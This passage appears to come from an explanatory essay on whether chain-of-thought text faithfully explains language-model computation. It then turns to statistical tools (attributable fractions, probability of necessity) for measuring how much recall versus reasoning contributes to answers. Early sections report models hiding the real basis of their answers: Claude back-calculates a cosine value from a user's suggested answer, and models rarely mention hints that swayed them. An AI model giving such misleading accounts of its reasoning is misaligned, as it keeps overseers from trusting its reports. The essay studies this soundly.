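The standard prompt may have contributed. It called for only "True" or "False", but Claude wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning anyway. With a second prompt that required it to look up every step in the operator's table, Claude made no errors on 300 problems, compared with 34 errors under the standard prompt. The second prompt also dropped the one-word limit, so it is unclear which change helped.

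The same study gives good evidence that written steps can matter. On 30 problems that applied TARN twice, GPT-4o answered 33% correctly with the standard prompt, usually after writing only a few tokens. When the researchers asked it to show its reasoning, it got all 30 right.

### An explanation after the fact

Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel routes to add 36 and 59, but when asked how it had done so, it described the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing them.

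In this example, the researchers asked Claude about its method after it had given its answer, so the description could not have helped it do the sum. The example differs in this respect from chains of thought, though it is often used as evidence against them.

In one Anthropic experiment, Claude had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5. It couldn't calculate the cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. A trace of Claude's internal activity showed that it worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it then wrote as the value of the cosine. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 instead, a trace showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

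### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation without further checks. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning given, and the text includes every critical influence. They also generally expect the reasoning to be sound, though they allow that a model may itself reason badly.

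In experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. The design of transformers may be part of the cause. A network can compute an answer by several routes at once, while a written explanation usually follows one. Because the routes can replace each other, deleting a step may not change the answer.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. The proportion was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

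Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought is unfaithful. The chain may be incomplete without being false, since any short description of a network's activity leaves things out. In their experiments with three small models, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. A separate analysis found that a hint could influence the answer through the written steps even when those steps didn't mention it.

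These results show that the text can affect the answer, which is only one of Barez and colleagues' requirements. Claude's 0.8 probably affected its final answer too, but the text gave a false impression of where the number came from.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains. They interpret the rise as a sign that the chains are incomplete. However, if each chain has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A reader who sees one chain would still usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in the form of data tags or black squares, extra chains made little difference.

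The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought need not report every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. They mainly disagree about what to call a chain that omits a decisive hint. Whatever it is called, such a chain leaves out the fact a reader most needs to understand why the model chose its answer.

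### When the model needs the text

The defense of chains of thought is stronger for problems that a model can't solve without them. On these problems, the text is part of the computation, because later forward passes can use the results written earlier. Barez and colleagues discuss this view and agree that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. The results on competition problems and on TARN both fit this view, since models did poorly with few or no written steps.

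Removing a model's written reasoning takes away both its content and the extra forward passes that produced it. Barez and colleagues cite work in which meaningless filler tokens helped models solve problems they had failed before. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each chain of thought with a single set of dots, so the loss of either the content or the extra passes could have changed the answer. Using filler of the same length as the chain would help separate the two effects.

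If a model solves Maya's sticker problem with its written steps but fails when researchers replace them with equally long filler, that is good evidence that it needed something in the steps. If researchers change the written 60 to 70 and the answer changes from 47 to 57, the model must be using that number. If the answer stays at 47, the model may still have used the 60 originally, because another computation could have taken over, as backup heads do.

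Neither test would show where the 60 came from. The model could have added 30 and 30, remembered the problem, or worked backwards from an answer in the prompt. Claude's 0.8 could pass both tests, even though Claude got it from the user's suggestion and not by calculating a cosine.

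## What can be concluded without assuming independence?

Changing a written step can show that a model's answer depended on it, but an answer can depend on several things at once. Suppose a model solves a problem by recalling a theorem and then drawing inferences from it. Removing either the theorem or the inferences would lose the whole answer, so the whole answer could be attributed to recall or, equally, to reasoning.

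### Causes that work together

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them for an individual event. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

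Researchers often instead measure how much of the variation across many cases goes with each cause. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which cases they study. For example, suppose a model succeeds only if it knows the right theorem and reasons correctly, and that these two conditions are unrelated across questions. If it knows the theorem for 90% of the questions and reasons correctly on 50%, differences in reasoning account for 82% of the variation in success, differences in recall for 9%, and their interaction for the remaining 9%. If it instead knows the theorem for 50% of the questions and reasons correctly on 90%, the figures for reasoning and recall are reversed, even though success still requires both.

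Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one of two factors may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, even if neither deserves particular credit in a single case. But he argues that analysis of variance, the usual statistical technique, measures this poorly.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they calculate attributable fractions, which are meant to give the proportion of disease cases due to an exposure. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) discusses lung cancer in people who smoked and worked with asbestos. Some of them would not have developed the disease if either exposure alone had been absent. These cases count toward both fractions, so the two add up to more than 100%. *On the evolution of concepts*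 (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes a definition of synergism as the existence of cases that occur only when both factors are present.

A model's answers can behave the same way. Suppose that of 100 correct answers, 60 need both recall and reasoning, 25 need only recall, and 15 need only reasoning. The model would lose 85 answers without recall and 75 without reasoning, which adds up to 160% of the correct answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the losses added up to only 50% of the correct answers, because either process alone could produce many of them.

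Greenland and Robins note that if each company responsible for an exposure paid its attributable fraction of the damages, a victim could receive more than the total loss. The payments add up to the total loss only if someone decides how to divide the cases the exposures caused jointly, which Greenland and Robins call a legal problem, not a scientific one. One possible rule is the Shapley value, which would split those cases evenly.

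They also separate two meanings of "attributable": the excess cases, and all the cases to which the exposure contributed. Suppose 24 people exposed to radiation develop leukemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The excess is 6 cases, or 25%. If the radiation caused new mutations in six people and affected nobody else, it also contributed to exactly 6 cases. But if it made everyone's leukemia appear five years earlier, it contributed to all 24. Both situations produce the same totals, so a larger study of the same kind could not distinguish them. Similarly, a model might still produce three quarters of its answers without recall, even though recall contributed to all of them.

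### Shares for a stated comparison

Lewontin's argument still allows some kinds of share. The 25% in the leukemia example is well defined whatever the biology, because it compares the cases that occurred within 20 years with those that would have occurred without radiation. We can likewise say what proportion of its correct answers on a particular test a model would lose if we replaced its written steps with filler. This proportion may differ on another test, and the proportions for different processes need not add up to 100%.

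Even a clearly stated comparison can be impossible to carry out exactly. For example, nobody can change a question's meaning without changing some of its words. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the effect of meaning from pairs of similar edits, one that changes both meaning and wording and one that changes only wording, by subtracting the second edit's effect from the first's. If the model's answer changed after 90% of the edits to both and 20% of the edits to wording alone, the estimated effect of meaning would be 70 percentage points. This assumes that both edits change the wording by about the same amount.

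### How much can two processes overlap?

If researchers know only how often each process succeeds, they can still set limits on the overlap *B*:

max(0, *R* + *A* − 1) ≤ *B* ≤ min(*R*, *A*)

When *R* and *A* are both 0.6, the overlap lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and assuming independence gives 0.36. The range is much narrower if one process nearly always succeeds. With *R* = 0.95 and *A* = 0.6, the overlap must lie between 0.55 and 0.60, so assuming independence can cause only a small error in the estimated overlap.

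If researchers have only *I* and *E*, and invariance holds, *A* can be anywhere from *E* to *I*. It equals *E* when the overlap is zero, which is the exclusivity relation described earlier, and *I* when the overlap equals *R*, which is the redundancy relation.

### The probability of necessity

A different quantity, which *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) calls the probability of necessity (PN), requires less information about the overlap. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that the cause was present and the outcome followed.

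Suppose 80 of 100 patients recover with a drug and 50 of 100 similar patients recover without it. The drug made the difference for at least 30 of the 80, because only 50 would have recovered anyway. It made the difference for at most 50, because only 50 would have stayed ill without it. PN is therefore between 37.5% (30/80) and 62.5% (50/80). It could be 62.5% only if the drug also prevented 20 other patients from recovering. The trial's totals can't rule this out, because no patient is observed both with and without the drug.

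If *p* is the success rate with the cause and *q* is the rate without it, the limits are:

max(0, *p* − *q*)/*p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*)/*p*

These limits require exogeneity, meaning that the cases with and without the cause are comparable, as they are in a randomized trial. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow them without adding data or assumptions. If we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the cause never prevents the outcome, PN equals the lower limit. Courts have sometimes held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. The lower limit supports this rule because it exceeds 50% when *p* is more than twice *q*.

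### What Claude would lose without familiarity

In the comparison of real and fictitious documents by Tighidet and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the familiar questions correctly and 92.30% of the unfamiliar ones. With familiarity as the cause and a correct answer as the outcome, the limits are:

(0.9567 − 0.9230)/0.9567 = 3.5%

(1 − 0.9230)/0.9567 = 8.0%

Claude answered 1,148 of the 1,200 questions correctly in the original version and failed the equivalent of 92 in the fictitious one. Between 40 and 92 of those failures were on questions it had originally answered correctly, because it originally failed only 52. Without familiarity, Claude would therefore have lost between about 3.5% and 8.0% of its correct answers on the original version.

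This calculation doesn't assume that recall and reasoning are independent. The two versions are also more comparable than the groups in most medical studies, because both come from the same templates. But the calculation does assume that the replacements removed familiarity and changed nothing else that matters. If invented names are harder to process, part of the loss in accuracy comes from that difficulty. The limits also don't account for sampling error in the two accuracy figures, which would be somewhat different with another set of documents.

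### Why this is not recall's whole contribution

The probability of necessity (PN) leaves out every answer that Claude could have reached without recall. In the example of 100 questions, the model would lose 20 of its 80 correct answers without recall, so PN is 25%, even though recall alone could have produced 60 answers.

If familiarity affected Claude only by supplying stored answers, and never did any harm, recall alone could have supplied anywhere from 3.4% to 95.7% of the answers to the familiar questions. A model could have stored almost every answer and still show only a small loss, if it could also work out most of them from the document. The assumption about familiarity is doubtful, though, because the models rarely gave the old answers when they failed.

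Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome in cases where both are absent. Familiarity would have corrected between 44% and 100% of Claude's failures on the fictitious questions. This range is far higher than 3.5–8.0% because it is a share of 92 failures instead of 1,148 successes.

Under exogeneity and monotonicity, the probability of sufficiency equals (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Process dissociation uses the same formula to estimate *A*, where *p* is *I*, the success rate when both processes can help, and *q* is *R*, the success rate when only the controlled process can. The estimate of *A* is therefore a probability of sufficiency, the chance that the automatic process succeeds when the controlled process fails.

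### Grouping the questions

Researchers can narrow the limits by calculating them separately for different kinds of cases. Kuroki and Cai (2012) do this with additional measurements in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*.

For example, OLMo 3 Instruct's accuracy fell from 69.25% to 66.42% when the details became fictitious, so the lower limit on PN is 4.1%. But that drop combines a fall of about 6.0 points on the 800 questions that the document answered with a rise of about 3.5 points on the 400 that it didn't. The fall on the 800 questions means that the model lost at least 48 of its 831 correct original answers, which raises the lower limit to 5.8%.

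Grouping requires no assumption about how the processes interact, but the comparison has to be fair within every group. Small groups also give uncertain rates. An apparent gain in a small group may be due only to chance, and adding up the losses while ignoring such gains would make the lower limit too high.

### Pairing each question with its altered version

Pairing is more informative because it shows which answers changed. Tighidet and colleagues report that Claude failed 5.51% of the fictitious counterparts of questions it had answered correctly (95% interval 4.36% to 6.75%). The next table compares this measure with the limits calculated from average accuracy alone, all as percentages of a model's correct original answers.

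| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Lost in paired results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.2 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 29.5 | 8.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 4.1 | 48.5 | 15.5 |

The limits are much wider for the less accurate models, because more of their gains and losses could cancel out. Assuming monotonicity would give the lower limit, which for Llama is only a fifth of the paired result. The pairs also provide direct evidence against that assumption, since Claude got the original version wrong for 2.07% of the fictitious questions it answered correctly.

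We can read the paired result as a probability of necessity only if we assume that the model's fictitious answer is the one it would have given to the original question had the content been unfamiliar. Random token selection did not cause the changes, because the models gave their most probable answer each time. But any change of wording can flip an answer. Comparing the answers to the ten fictitious versions of a question would show how often this happens when familiarity stays the same.

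Random token selection would bring back some of the uncertainty. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in either version. If tokens were sampled separately for each version, the model would get the other version wrong in 30% of the cases where it answered the original correctly, even if familiarity had no effect. Even if we knew both rates exactly, PN for that question could be anywhere between 0% and 43%.

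### Extra kinds of response

Counting new correct answers, old answers and other errors separately can reveal a failure of invariance, but it doesn't show the overlap between reasoning and recall, because a model that gives the new correct answer might also have been able to recall the old one.

A researcher could ask the model for both the answer it remembers and the answer it works out. This would measure the overlap directly if the model reported its memory accurately and if recalling the old answer did not affect its reasoning, but both conditions are doubtful. The option to skip a moral dilemma also required an extra assumption about when people would use it.

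### Estimating the dependence

Another approach is to include the dependence between the processes in the model as an unknown. If φ is the correlation between success of one process and success of the other across questions, then:

*B* = *RA* + φ√[*R*(1 − *R*)*A*(1 − *A*)]

Even a rough estimate of the correlation, φ, can narrow the range of *A* considerably. A correlation of zero means independence. With *I* = 0.80 and *E* = 0.20, *A* can lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.80 if nothing is known about φ. If other evidence showed that φ was between 0 and 0.17, *A* would lie between 0.50 and about 0.60.

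The two scores can't provide that evidence, so researchers need the richer data Hirshman called for. The hierarchical models described earlier can estimate such correlations, but they assume both particular distributions and independence for each person and word. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be misleading even if it looks precise.

### Intervening on a step or on the training

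Researchers can also change a possible cause directly. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) uses the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to assess models' reasoning. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines necessity for a single written step. The researcher replaces that step with a wrong one, keeps the correct steps before it, and lets the later steps adapt. As with the altered steps described earlier, a right answer shows that the model can do without the step, but the model may still have used the original step.

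Researchers can intervene on recall by controlling what a model sees in training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that add test questions to the training text. Some of them train models from scratch, adding the questions either alone or with their answers. Exposure is then a cause that researchers set themselves and don't have to infer afterwards, but training a large model from scratch many times would be extremely expensive.

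*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used a method that needs less computation: it trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Each of 2,048 tasks offered four values for completing a database query or a Python program. The model could not work out the correct value from the task, because only a private list specified it. For each model and each kind of task, Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half of the tasks and another on the answers to the other half, so for every task, one adapter had been trained on its answer and the other had not.

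Without exposure, the models chose correctly about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. The gain was similar when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points) and remained positive when he changed their data structures or programming interfaces (2.80 to 5.60 points).

This is strong evidence that exposure caused the gains, because both adapters had similar training and were compared on the same tasks. But lucky guesses still leave PN, the share of correct answers for which exposure was necessary, uncertain. In the case with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 25.01% to 35.67%. These averages alone are consistent with a PN anywhere from 30% to 100%. If we assume that exposure never made a correct answer wrong, PN is 30%.

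The size of the gain is also specific to this setup. Singh repeated each answer 64 times in training, chose how strongly the adapters affected the models, and did not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. He also made the answers impossible to work out, so reasoning could not supply them, but this removed the overlap that matters in ordinary tests. Measuring that overlap would require giving models tasks they can solve by reasoning, and testing each model with and without exposure to the answers, and also with its reasoning blocked.
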